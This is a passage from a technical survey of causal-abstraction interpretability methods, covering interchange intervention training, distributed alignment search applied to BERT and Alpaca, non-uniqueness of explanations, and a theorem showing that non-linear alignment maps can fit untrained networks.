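In behaviour, IIT alone is clearly better than multi-task training only on novel sizes. On novel colours and lengths, the differences are smaller than the variation across each method's three runs. Combining the two methods gives the highest figure in every column. Multi-task training also helped more here than on the digits, raising IIA on novel colours from 44.26% to 68.42%, almost as high as IIT did. Encoding a variable at the right place doesn't force a network to use it, but the later layers of some networks do.

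The last two columns show that the method fell far short of teaching the whole algorithm. The target model handles a south-western object like any other, since it only has to combine the distances south and west. The best network managed this about one time in seven. On long sequences, the same network was right in 25.82% of cases but passed only 8.49% of the swaps, so many of its correct answers can't be attributed to the target algorithm. Geiger and colleagues also found that results depended heavily on which hidden states they aligned with which variables, and on how they paired base and source inputs. They left the effect of pairing for later research.

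### Perfect answers without the chosen structure

In the third experiment, a network's behaviour gives no indication of whether it realises the causal model. The experiment uses MQNLI, an artificial data set of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "every baker happily eats some stale bread" contradicts "some angry baker does not eat some bread".

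The target model has one intermediate variable, which holds the logical relation between the two verb phrases. In the example, "happily eats some stale bread" entails "eat some bread". The model then combines this relation with the subjects and the negation to get the relation between the whole sentences. An earlier analysis had found that BERT, a pretrained language model with 12 layers, reached about 90% accuracy after training on the task and partly represented relations of this kind. Geiger and colleagues conjectured that BERT would solve the task completely if it represented the relation fully. They aligned the variable with the activations at the verb of the first sentence, and repeated the experiment at six layers.

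For this they drew a million pairs of base and source sentences. Random swaps often leave the correct label unchanged, so they tried to make sure that half the sources for each base would change it.

IIT brought both accuracy and IIA to nearly 100% when the variable was at the seventh of BERT's 12 layers or higher. Accuracy was lower when the variable was at the earliest layers. One plausible reason is that the network had too few layers below the swap to combine the words of two sentences into a relation. Data augmentation, which replaced verb phrases in the text rather than hidden activations, also gave near-perfect accuracy, but its IIA stayed very low.

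The two architectures could explain why the results differ from those for the digits. In an early convolutional layer, the information about each digit is still at that digit's position in the image. In BERT, every layer can move information between words, so a network can compute the relation between two verb phrases without collecting it at one verb. Augmentation rewards the right label wherever the network stores the relation, while IIT rewards it only if the relation passes through the chosen place.

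Geiger and colleagues conclude that IIT is necessary for a model that is both interpretable and accurate on this task. Their experiment supports only the narrower claim that augmentation didn't produce the target structure at the verb. The augmented network may hold the same relation at another word, across several words, or in other coordinates of the same layer, but they didn't look for it there. They tested the IIT network exactly where they had trained it to pass the test.

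More recent evidence confirms that accuracy doesn't determine a network's internal structure. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then used interchange interventions on every possible set of hidden units to find the smallest set that carried the answer. This set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Because they tested every set, their result doesn't depend on guessing where to look, as the MQNLI comparison does. It shows that the mechanisms differ in size, but not whether the networks follow different algorithms.

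### What "more interpretable" means

Geiger and colleagues summarise the three experiments by calling their networks "more interpretable in the sense that they more successfully realize the target causal model". The part about realizing the causal model is accurate, since they measured the share of swaps that had the predicted effect. But they didn't ask anyone to use a network's internal states to predict its answers, find its mistakes or decide when to trust it, so the experiments don't show whether IIT helps people understand a network in that everyday sense.

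The step from one sense to the other isn't unreasonable, since people can reason about a short target model instead of the network that realises it. But the target model is readable because researchers wrote it that way. IIT would work the same way, and could reach the same IIA, with a target model of a thousand cryptic variables.

*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model's formal structure isn't enough to make it interpretable, because someone also has to map its parts to concepts that people understand. An abstract interpretation specifies what a variable stands for, such as brightness. A concrete interpretation gives the meaning of its particular states, for example that 0 is dark and 1 is bright. In the ReaSCAN network, IIT provides only an abstract interpretation. The alignment specifies what each block of 25 numbers stands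 for, and training makes this at least partly true. To tell that the 25 numbers for colour mean "yellow", a reader still has to run the network on commands whose colour is known and compare the activations.

The target model also does not explain the steps it treats as single units, so IIT made readable only the part of the computation that the researchers understood before they started. In the digit task, the target model explains how the network uses the pointer to choose one of the other three digits, but not how the network recognises any of the four. If the network mistakes a badly written 7 for a 1 and selects the wrong corner, the target model can explain the consequences of the mistake but not its cause.

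Comparisons of IIA between networks have another bias. In IIT, the researcher supplies both the target model and the alignment and imposes them on the network. Tomaszewski (2026) notes this in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, contrasting IIT with a method in which the network's organisation is hidden from the learner. A network trained in the ordinary way was not trained to match that alignment, so its low score only shows that it is less readable at that location.

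### Why train a network when the algorithm is known

Researchers can write down the algorithm for the digit task, but they still need to train a network because this target model can't recognise handwriting. It gets the value of each digit from what Geiger and colleagues call an oracle, which looks up the correct label of a training image. The oracle has no entry for a new, unlabelled picture, so the target model can't produce an answer. The network has to learn to recognise handwriting from examples, while the target model specifies what the network should do with the digits once it has recognised them.

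This answer doesn't apply to the other two experiments. The ReaSCAN target model reads the command and the grid directly and solves every case, including the long sequences and the south-western objects. The MQNLI target model supplies all the labels for its task. Neither task needs a network, so these experiments test whether training can instil a known structure. Their practical value depends on other tasks where people know part of the solution and a network has to learn the rest.

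Spelling is a task of this sort. Most language models split text into chunks of several letters, called subwords, and often fail to identify the letters in a chunk. *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses IIT to train a network to represent those letters. The target model for reversing a word has one variable per letter. Each letter is assigned its own 16 of the 512 numbers that the network's first layer computes for a chunk. As in the digit task, the letters share a type, so a swap can copy the first letter of "def" into the place of the last letter of "abc". The network is then trained to output "dba" instead of "cba".

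The six tasks ranged from reversal to correcting spelling in context and finding hidden words that match a definition. Models that read text letter by letter remained better at purely formal tasks such as reversal, but the subword models trained with IIT did best on tasks that also required meaning and context. The network was no larger than BERT, whose layers compute 768 numbers per token, so this work extends IIT more to harder tasks than to larger networks.

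Huang and colleagues also used the alignment after training. They averaged the 16 numbers for each letter over many words. They then replaced chunks that the network had never seen in training with familiar chunks and wrote the averaged letters into the aligned positions, which allowed the network to manipulate the new words. These averages come close to the concrete interpretation that the ReaSCAN alignment lacks, since they identify which pattern stands for which letter. The network's success with them is better evidence of a usable representation than IIA alone. *InterpBench* (2024) used a stricter version of IIT to train networks with known alignments as test cases for explanation methods.

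The main obstacle to wider use is that someone has to supply the target model. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) describes the same requirement for a related method that searches trained networks for variables. Someone has to provide a program that runs, along with pairs of inputs for which the correct answer after a swap is known. Few practical problems come with such a program. Blood glucose is an exception because physiologists have built detailed simulators of how the body processes sugar and insulin.

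In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, Esponera and Cinà (2025) used one of these simulators, simglucose, as the target model for people with type 1 diabetes. They first had to make it acyclic, because glucose and insulin affect each other in a loop, while this kind of causal model computes each variable once, after its parents. They then trained a simple layered network to predict glucose at different times after a meal. The simulator can't replace the network because it needs parameters of the patient's body that nobody measures in everyday care. A network can learn to predict glucose without them and could run on data from wearable devices.

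Esponera and Cinà report that networks trained with IIT predicted glucose more accurately than those with standard training. They also broke the loss down by variable to see how well the network had captured each part of the simulated physiology. The 2022 experiments didn't include this diagnostic use of IIT, which may be more useful for a clinical model than a small gain in accuracy.

Esponera and Cinà call these results preliminary. The gain in accuracy alone also doesn't show that a network follows the simulator's steps, since a network trained with augmentation on MQNLI gave near-perfect answers without having the target structure at the chosen place.

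## Finding an algorithm in a network that is already trained

Interchange intervention training changes a network's weights until the network follows a chosen algorithm. A researcher can use almost the same loss to search a trained network for a place where it already follows such an algorithm, without changing the weights. Geiger and colleagues introduced this search in 2023 as distributed alignment search (DAS) and first tried it on a puzzle that psychologists had long used to study abstract thought in children and animals.

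### Same or different, twice

The puzzle, hierarchical equality, has four objects in two pairs. The answer is true if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, while (A, B, C, C) is false. For objects $w$, $x$, $y$ and $z$, the rule is $(w = x) = (y = z)$.

David Premack introduced a version of the task in 1983. In their 2025 paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues report that humans and chimpanzees have succeeded at it, while pigeons and other primates have not. Some researchers argued that the task requires symbols and that neural networks would fail on objects they had never seen. Networks could in fact handle new objects, which raised the question of whether they had learned the algorithm psychologists had in mind.

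Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network on 1.92 million examples, with each object represented by a list of random numbers. It reached 100% accuracy, including on new objects. They then compared three target models, all of which solve the task perfectly:

- **Both equalities:** one variable for whether the first pair matches, another for whether the second pair matches, and a final step that compares them.
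- **Left equality:** a variable for the first pair only, with the rest of the work left to the final step.
- **First object:** a variable that copies $w$, with all the comparing left to the final step.

An engineer can build a network for this task in which small groups of neurons match the variables. Geiger and colleagues wrote one by hand, using a single number for each object. Two neurons in its first layer compute

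$$\max(0,\ w - x) \quad\text{and}\quad \max(0,\ x - w).$$

Both neurons are 0 if the first pair matches, and exactly one is positive if it doesn't. So together they represent the first equality, and two more neurons do the same for the second pair.

Training rarely divides information this neatly. It tends to spread each piece over many neurons, and each neuron carries part of several pieces. When Geiger and colleagues tried blocks of adjacent neurons in the trained network, the best IIA for the model with both equalities was 0.60, where chance is about 0.50. Another group of neurons might still work, because they tried only 32 of the roughly 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons out of 32. At their speed of about one candidate per second, trying them all would take 19 years.

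The 0.60 may be wrong, because the paper prints the same nine brute-force scores for a later experiment on a different network and task. One of the two sets is probably a copying mistake. A second baseline without this problem replaces the best alignment that DAS found with the nearest one that uses whole neurons. It scores at most 0.73.

### Learning a rotation

The "and" network with the 20-degree rotation showed that a variable can be invisible in single neurons but plain in other coordinates. DAS learns those coordinates from data:

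1. The researcher freezes the weights, then picks a layer $N$, a target variable $X$ and the number $k$ of coordinates that will stand for $X$.
2. She runs the network on a base input $b$ and a source input $s$ and records the layer's activations, $n(b)$ and $n(s)$.
3. She multiplies both by an orthogonal matrix $R$, which rotates them without stretching them.
4. She replaces the first $k$ rotated coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotates the result back, and lets the network finish its run.
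5. She compares the output with the target model's output after the matching swap, and adjusts $R$ to bring the two closer.

If $P_k$ keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the others to zero, the layer's new activations are

$$n' = R^{-1}\Big[(I - P_k)\,R\,n(b) + P_k\,R\,n(s)\Big].$$

When $R$ changes nothing, this is an ordinary swap of $k$ neurons. The loss for a single variable is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DAS}}(R) = \sum_{b,\,s} \mathrm{Loss}\Big(\mathrm{IntInv}(H^*, b, s, X),\ L_{N \leftarrow n'}(b)\Big).$$

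IIT keeps the coordinates fixed and minimises a sum of the same form by changing the weights $\theta$. DAS changes only $R$, so the network's answers to ordinary inputs stay the same. The search for $R$ took about eight minutes for a layer of the equality network.

The researcher still chooses the layer, the target model and $k$ by hand. If the optimisation is flexible enough, it may also find coordinates that steer the output even though the network never used them for the task. When Geiger and colleagues tested this on untrained networks, DAS couldn't raise IIA if the hidden layer was small, but it could if the layer was far larger than the input.

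### What the rotation revealed

These are the IIA scores for a network with 16 neurons per layer and eight coordinates per variable:

| Target model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Left equality | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| First object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The scores come from the same data used to fit the rotation, and each is the best of three attempts. In the first layer, the model with both equalities fits perfectly. By the second layer, the network has probably begun to merge the two results into an answer, so there would be no separate result for the first pair to swap.

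A network that computes both equalities also realises the simpler model in which only one is a variable, so the high score for left equality isn't evidence against the model with both. The table is evidence against the first-object model, at least for alignments that a rotation can express.

Geiger and colleagues then tested whether the coordinates for the first equality held the relation or just a copy of the objects. They froze the first rotation and trained a second one inside those coordinates to look for the identity of $w$. The result was at chance (0.51), which supports the view that the network had computed the relation and that those coordinates no longer held the objects.

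The same check changed the conclusion about a second network, BERT, which was fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence entails another that differs in a single word, such as "taxi" instead of "car". A target model with one variable for negation and another for the relation between the two words reached an IIA of 100% at BERT's ninth layer. But when Geiger and colleagues applied the second rotation, they found the identity of a word inside the coordinates for the relation, with an IIA of up to 98%. They concluded that these coordinates held a "data structure" of two words. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so the swaps alone can't show whether the coordinates store the relation or only the words. Despite the IIA of 100%, BERT may only have collected the words by the ninth layer, without yet comparing them.

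### A language model that compares prices

In the same year, *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied DAS to Alpaca, a general-purpose language model with 7 billion parameters that follows written instructions. Alpaca is weak by today's standards, but Wu and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to apply these methods to a large model that nobody had trained specially for the task.

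The prompt asked Alpaca to say yes if an amount lay between two prices and no otherwise. The amounts ranged from 0.00 to 9.99 dollars, and the two prices were 2.50 to 7.50 dollars apart because Alpaca made too many errors with smaller or larger gaps. On these prompts, Alpaca was right 85% of the time.

Each layer of Alpaca computes 4,096 numbers for every token (a word or part of a word), so trying every possible $k$ would have meant thousands of searches. Wu and colleagues therefore developed Boundless DAS, which learns $k$ as part of the search. It starts with a soft boundary, where nearby coordinates take part of their value from the source and part from the base. The boundary sharpens during training until each coordinate takes its value entirely from one or the other. The search ended up using only 5–10% of the coordinates for a variable.

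They tested four target models, and each would solve the task without error:

| Intermediate variable | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the amount above the lower price? | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Is it above the lower price, and is it below the upper one? (two variables) | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the two prices | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The pair of prices as one interval | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

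The midpoint and interval models score around 0.7, but a random rotation already gives them most of that score. The two models that check the boundaries gain 0.36 to 0.40 over a random rotation. Their scores exceed Alpaca's own accuracy of 0.85 because a swap can move the network from a state that leads to a mistake into one that doesn't. The results by position suggest that Alpaca finishes the boundary checks around layer 10, shortly after reading the amount, and later copies their outcomes to the last token, where it produces its answer.

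Wu and colleagues then kept the learned rotation and changed the prompts. A rotation fitted to prices between 5.49 and 8.49 dollars worked just as well for 2.51 to 5.51 dollars, with an IIA of 0.95. The IIA was 0.83 both when they added irrelevant text before the instruction and when they asked for "True" and "False" instead of yes and no. With the new answer words, the match broke down only in the top layers at the last token, where a model would have to turn the result of the checks into an answer word.

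The best IIA was still 0.71 on prompts that Alpaca answered wrongly. Wu and colleagues took this as a sign that Alpaca uses the same mechanism on these prompts and narrowly misses the right answer. This evidence is weaker than the rest because these prompts have only two possible answers and the researchers gave no separate random baseline for them.

The changed prompts were a stricter test than the original ones. In an untrained copy of the same architecture, Boundless DAS reached an IIA of up to 69% on the original prompts, slightly above the 66% from always giving the most common answer. On the changed prompts, the alignment's IIA dropped to 0%.

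A low score is harder to interpret because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a failed search doesn't show that the structure is missing. The network might encode a variable in a way that no rotation can separate, or the researchers might not have thought of the right target model.

### Predicting when a model will be wrong

If an explanation captures how a network gets its answers, it should help predict the network's behaviour on inputs that weren't used to find the explanation. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* by predicting whether a language model would answer unfamiliar inputs correctly.

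They took target models that earlier work had already checked and used DAS to locate the variables on familiar inputs. Then they changed the inputs in ways that shouldn't matter but made the models less accurate. In the price task, for instance, they replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign.

Their stronger method, counterfactual simulation, takes the value $v(x)$ that the located variable has on an unfamiliar input $x$ and copies it into runs on $m$ familiar inputs $b_1, \dots, b_m$. If the network has computed the variable in its usual way, this value should produce the same answer in all those runs. For a one-word answer, the score is in essence

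$$\mathrm{score}(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} P\big(y_x \mid \text{input } b_i,\ V \leftarrow v(x)\big),$$

where $V$ is the located variable and $y_x$ is the answer that the network itself gave to $x$. Nobody needs to know the correct answer to $x$. A low score suggests that the answer came from something other than the usual mechanism, and is therefore less likely to be right. A second method, value probing, looks at how close the variable is to the boundary between two of its possible values.

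Huang and colleagues compared both methods with the network's confidence and with classifiers that read internal activations chosen without causal analysis. They used five tasks, including completing a sentence with the right name, recalling facts and answering exam questions. They scored each method by AUC-ROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. On familiar inputs, the causal methods did about as well as confidence scores or slightly better. On unfamiliar inputs they did clearly better, and counterfactual simulation improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods.

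This is better evidence of an explanation's value than a high IIA, because the located variables predicted something that the search had not optimised for. However, the method only works for tasks with a known target model, and it would wrongly predict a mistake if the network reached the correct answer by an unusual route.

### One network, many algorithms

Wu and colleagues noted that even an IIA of 100% would identify a correct structure, but perhaps not the only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how many structures can fit by studying networks small enough to search very extensively.

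Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They tested two algorithms. One computes "A or B" and "not both", then returns true if both results are true. The other computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", then returns true if either result is true. They tried all groups of neurons that might hold the intermediate results and found 159 distinct mappings with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm. By their count, 56 formulas of limited depth compute XOR, and they had tested only two.

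Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, as many interpretability researchers do. They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that compute XOR correctly on their own, and then asked what each neuron in a circuit does. They found 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in all, partly because one neuron can be interpreted as several different logic gates. For example, a neuron's activation might be 0 when neither input is true, 1 when one is, and 2 when both are. This neuron computes OR if a researcher counts every activation above 0.5 as true, but AND if the threshold is 1.5.

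When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the counts, up to about four gates, so training on more tasks may leave fewer rival explanations. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one.

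These are toy networks with only four basic inputs, and nobody can list all the explanations of a large language model. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks has to show why it would. They also consider the reply that uniqueness may not matter, because an explanation is good enough if people can use it to predict and control the network. The work on unfamiliar inputs is an example of such use.

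A network trained to realise one algorithm may realise several others too. This ambiguity does no harm if the engineer only needs the chosen algorithm to fit, but it matters when someone asks which algorithm a trained network uses. A perfect IIA alone isn't enough to answer that question, because a rival algorithm may fit just as well.

### Right on every tested input

An explanation can also fit every input in a test and still be wrong about the cause. For example, a network might have two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and one hidden neuron. The hidden neuron copies $x_1$, the output copies the hidden neuron, and $x_2$ has no effect. If the test contains only the cases (0, 0) and (1, 1), the incorrect explanation that the output copies $x_2$ fits both.

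Now suppose the target model copies its single input to an intermediate variable and then to the output. Its input is aligned with $x_2$ and its intermediate variable with the hidden neuron. Because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the test inputs, every swap of the hidden neuron has the predicted effect, and the IIA is 100%. But under this explanation, the output depends on $x_2$, which the network ignores. For the input (1, 0), the target model predicts 0, but the network outputs 1. Testing on all four inputs would lower the IIA to 50%.

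Even if the explanation were restricted to cases where the inputs are equal, it would still be wrong about the mechanism, because $x_1$ determines the output in those cases too. The restriction would make its predictions correct, and explanations of typical behaviour often need such conditions. In a language model, two features of a prompt may likewise always occur together in the test set without anyone noticing. Changing the prompts, as Wu and colleagues did, can separate such features, but only if a researcher thinks to vary them independently.

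Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests an explanation by making only replacements that should leave the output unchanged if the explanation is right. If the explanation depends on whether an amount is above the lower price, the researcher replaces the relevant activations with ones from another prompt where the amount is also above it. She replaces activations that the explanation treats as irrelevant with ones from arbitrary inputs. She also unfolds the network into a tree, so that each path from input to output can carry a different input. If performance falls on average, the explanation has left something out. In the two-input network, scrubbing would expose the mistake as long as the researcher can replace $x_1$ and $x_2$ separately, because replacing the supposedly irrelevant $x_1$ would change the output. However, an explanation that counts every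 detail of the input as relevant passes automatically, because it permits no replacements.

### Comparing networks instead of explanations

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) respond to non-uniqueness by asking whether two networks share an explanation, without asking what that explanation is. They define two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

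To estimate this, they make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. They then check whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. Activations are similar if a linear map can turn one set into the other. The score, called congruity, is 1 if a network is as likely to be closer to the other network as to its own variant, and 0 if each network is always closer to its own variant.

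Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and produced 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

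They also compared GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of language models, on sentences that the model has to complete with the correct one of two names. Earlier research had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. Average congruity was 0.73 within GPT-2, 0.92 within Pythia and 0.13 between the families. This gives researchers some reason to apply findings from a small Pythia model to a larger one.

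With this approach, researchers can compare networks without settling which of their many explanations is correct. It doesn't choose among the 159 mappings for the XOR network or produce a readable algorithm. It also requires knowing which parts of a network are safe to alter, which Sun and Toneva took from the earlier circuit research for GPT-2 and Pythia. To calibrate the method, they needed networks with known algorithms, so they built and trained their own.

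## Untrained networks that pass the test

Distributed alignment search (DAS) transforms a layer's activations only by rotating them before a swap. In 2025, Sutter and colleagues proved that without this limit, and under five assumptions, a perfect alignment exists between any network and any algorithm for the task the network solves. They also fitted complicated alignment maps to networks with random weights, and some of these untrained networks scored almost perfectly on the test.

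### The theorem and its proof

A rotation is only one kind of alignment map. The definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible re-description of a layer's activations, even one that sends every single state to an arbitrary new place, as long as no two states end up in the same place. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues covers all such functions. Its assumptions are:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, even if the list never ends. This holds for text and for digital images.
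- Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible answer.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

None of these assumptions concerns *how* the network solves the task. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if we ignore rounding, transformers (the architecture behind most language models) almost certainly satisfy the second assumption when their weights are random. The third can fail in theory for models with a very large vocabulary, though in practice language models seem able to produce every word in their vocabulary.

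The proof amounts to building a lookup table, and the "and" network with two hidden units is small enough to show how. This network answers true if its two hidden values add up to more than 1. Now take a target model that first checks whether the two inputs are equal, stores the result in a variable $V$, and answers true if both $V$ and the first input are true. It gives the right answer in all four cases, although no part of the network compares the inputs. We can still construct a perfect alignment:

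1. Number the hidden layer's four natural states from 1 to 4, for the inputs (true, true), (true, false), (false, true) and (false, false). Give state $k$ the new coordinates $(k, k)$. The first coordinate will stand for $V$. Each coordinate identifies the input on its own, so the first determines $V$ and the second determines everything else the target model needs.
2. A swap takes the first coordinate from the source and the second from the base. This creates 12 mixed pairs, such as (4, 2), that don't yet correspond to any hidden state.
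3. For each mixed pair, look up the target model's answer and choose an unused hidden state for which the network gives the same answer. For (4, 2), the source's inputs are equal and the base's first input is true, so the answer should be true. The hidden state (0.7, 0.7) will do, because its sum is 1.4.

Three of the mixed pairs need a state with a sum above 1, and nine need a state with a sum of at most 1. There are infinitely many of each, so there are enough for every pair. Every swap now has the predicted effect, so the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%.

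The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. The natural states and their mixtures can be put in a list, but the activations that lead to any given answer are too numerous for any list, so at least one is always unused.

A linear map couldn't have done this. With the base fixed at (true, false), the target model requires the answer true for the sources (true, true) and (false, false), and false for the other two. Under a linear map, the sum after a swap is an amount from the base plus an amount from the source. The source amounts for (true, true) and (false, false) have the same total as those for (true, false) and (false, true), so the first two sums can't both exceed a threshold that neither of the others exceeds.

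The construction also needs numbers of unlimited precision, because a single coordinate has to identify the whole input. A 32-bit number has only about 4.3 billion possible values, far fewer than there are ten-word sentences. A real network can therefore only approximate the construction, but 32 bits are more than enough to give each input in a test set of a few thousand its own value.

### Maps for networks that nobody trained

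A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether one can be found. They replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network, which they could make more powerful by adding layers. They started with hierarchical equality, the puzzle about two pairs of objects.

Under rotations, the two comparison algorithms again fitted a trained three-layer network much better in the first layer than in the third. With a ten-layer map, both fitted almost perfectly in every layer. The poorer fit in the third layer under rotations was therefore evidence about what a rotation can separate, and only indirectly about where the network stops keeping the results of its comparisons. With the most complicated maps tested, the algorithm with both comparisons reached an IIA of over 80% in the first layer of a network with random weights.

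The second task used Pythia language models. A sentence introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and stops just before naming the person Kristi gives something to. The language model should continue with "Juana". The target model has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it outputs the other name.

Sutter and colleagues tested four model sizes, and only the two larger ones (160 and 410 million parameters) learn this task. Yet with a non-linear map, the algorithm fitted the untrained versions of all four almost perfectly. It fitted the fully trained versions of the two smaller models less well. The researchers suspect that these models' activations become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which makes it harder for the map to recover the necessary information.

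An untrained language model can't complete such sentences, so the map must have supplied the ability. When the same sentence is both base and source, the swap changes nothing, the reversible map restores the original activations, and the model gives its usual useless answer. The right names appear only after a swap between different sentences, when the map produces activations that the model would not have produced for the base.

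Strictly speaking, the algorithm isn't an abstraction of these untrained models, because its outputs differ from theirs even without an intervention. The models also violate the theorem's fifth assumption. The mismatch in outputs barely affects IIA, because a random sample rarely pairs an input with itself. Reports of IIA should therefore always include the network's ordinary accuracy.

The model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map fitted almost perfectly before the first step and throughout training. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect fit only later. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

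Sutter and colleagues admit that this makes them lean towards linear maps, but say they can't justify the preference formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even these maps may have learned part of the task.

### Existence, learning and new names

For hierarchical equality, IIA for the algorithm that only copies the first object stayed near 50%, roughly chance, with no map, with linear maps and with non-linear ones. According to the theorem, a perfect map exists for this algorithm too. Further experiments suggested that the hidden states do contain the first object and that the reversible network was too small to use it.

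A map can also fit the inputs used to find it and fail on others. The maps in the main experiments worked on test inputs that the search had not used. But the IIA was low in an additional experiment on the name task, where the test sentences contained only names that were missing from the training sentences. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names, which is closer to the lookup table in the proof than to a general method for finding the giver. Tests with new kinds of input, like the changed prompts for Alpaca, are therefore much more informative than a random held-out sample.

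Sutter and colleagues call the underlying problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, but if they allow all maps, they can find any algorithm, so finding one is no longer informative. Between these extremes, they have no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a higher score.

Researchers don't yet know how often the first risk matters. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store symbols non-linearly, partly in the size of an activation pattern rather than its direction. But in their 2025 paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model realises a causal variable non-linearly.

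Interpretability researchers had the same argument about probes, the classifiers that read a variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe can compute the variable itself, even if the network never does. Researchers proposed controls for memorisation and penalties for complex probes, but never agreed on one method. Many hoped that interventions would settle the argument, because a swap tests whether the network uses a variable as well as whether the variable is readable. But a powerful alignment map can itself do the computing, both before and after the swap.

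### Why a rock might run any program

Philosophers faced a similar problem decades earlier. Hilary Putnam (in 1988) and John Searle (in 1992) attacked the idea that a physical system implements a computation whenever we can map its states onto the computation's states. A rock warming in the sun passes through a series of physical states, and we can label these, in order, with the states of any program. By this standard, the rock runs the program. Saying that a brain performs some computation would then be uninformative, because a rock performs it too.

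David Chalmers replied that the standard was too weak. A list of what the rock did leaves out what it *would* have done from a different starting point, and an implementation has to get those cases right too. He also required the computation's state to have several components, each matched to its own part of the physical system, with the parts influencing one another as the components do.

Causal abstraction has requirements of the same kind. It tests hypothetical cases by intervention and assigns each variable its own part of the network. Geiger and colleagues call the theorem an even stronger triviality argument because it holds despite these requirements. It can hold because the alignment map itself defines the coordinates that count as "parts". If each part had to be a group of neurons, the proof would fail.

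The theorem is narrower than the argument about the rock in that it covers only systems that already solve the task, and only algorithms for that task. For example, it doesn't imply that a rock implements an algorithm for completing sentences, because a rock can't complete them. We can still distinguish networks that can do a task from those that can't, but the theorem removes the distinction between two ways of doing it.

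### A circuit without the second comparison

Geiger and colleagues illustrate what is at stake with two small circuits for hierarchical equality. Each has four inputs, $A_1$ to $A_4$, with the values 0 and 1. Write $\mathrm{eq}(a, b)$ for the function that is 1 if $a$ and $b$ are the same and 0 otherwise. The first circuit, $M$, compares each pair and then compares the results:

$$B_1 = \mathrm{eq}(A_1, A_2), \qquad B_2 = \mathrm{eq}(A_3, A_4), \qquad C = \mathrm{eq}(B_1, B_2).$$

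The second circuit, $M^*$, also compares the first pair, but computes the final answer directly from all four inputs:

$$D_1 = \mathrm{eq}(A_1, A_2), \qquad D_2 = \mathrm{eq}\big(\mathrm{eq}(A_1, A_2),\, \mathrm{eq}(A_3, A_4)\big), \qquad C = D_2.$$

The formula for $D_2$ includes a comparison of the second pair, but the circuit computes $D_2$ in a single step, which could be a table with 16 rows, so no variable holds the result of that comparison. $D_1$ holds the result for the first pair, but nothing depends on it.

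We can nevertheless re-describe $M^*$ as if it had the missing variable. $D_2$ is 1 when the two comparisons agree, so someone who knows $D_1$ and $D_2$ can work out the second comparison. The re-description is

$$B_1 = D_1, \qquad B_2 = \mathrm{eq}(D_1, D_2).$$

The re-description is reversible, since $D_2 = \mathrm{eq}(B_1, B_2)$. For the input (1, 1, 1, 0), the circuit $M^*$ has $D_1 = 1$ and $D_2 = 0$. The re-description gives $B_1 = 1$ and $B_2 = 0$, the same values as in $M$.

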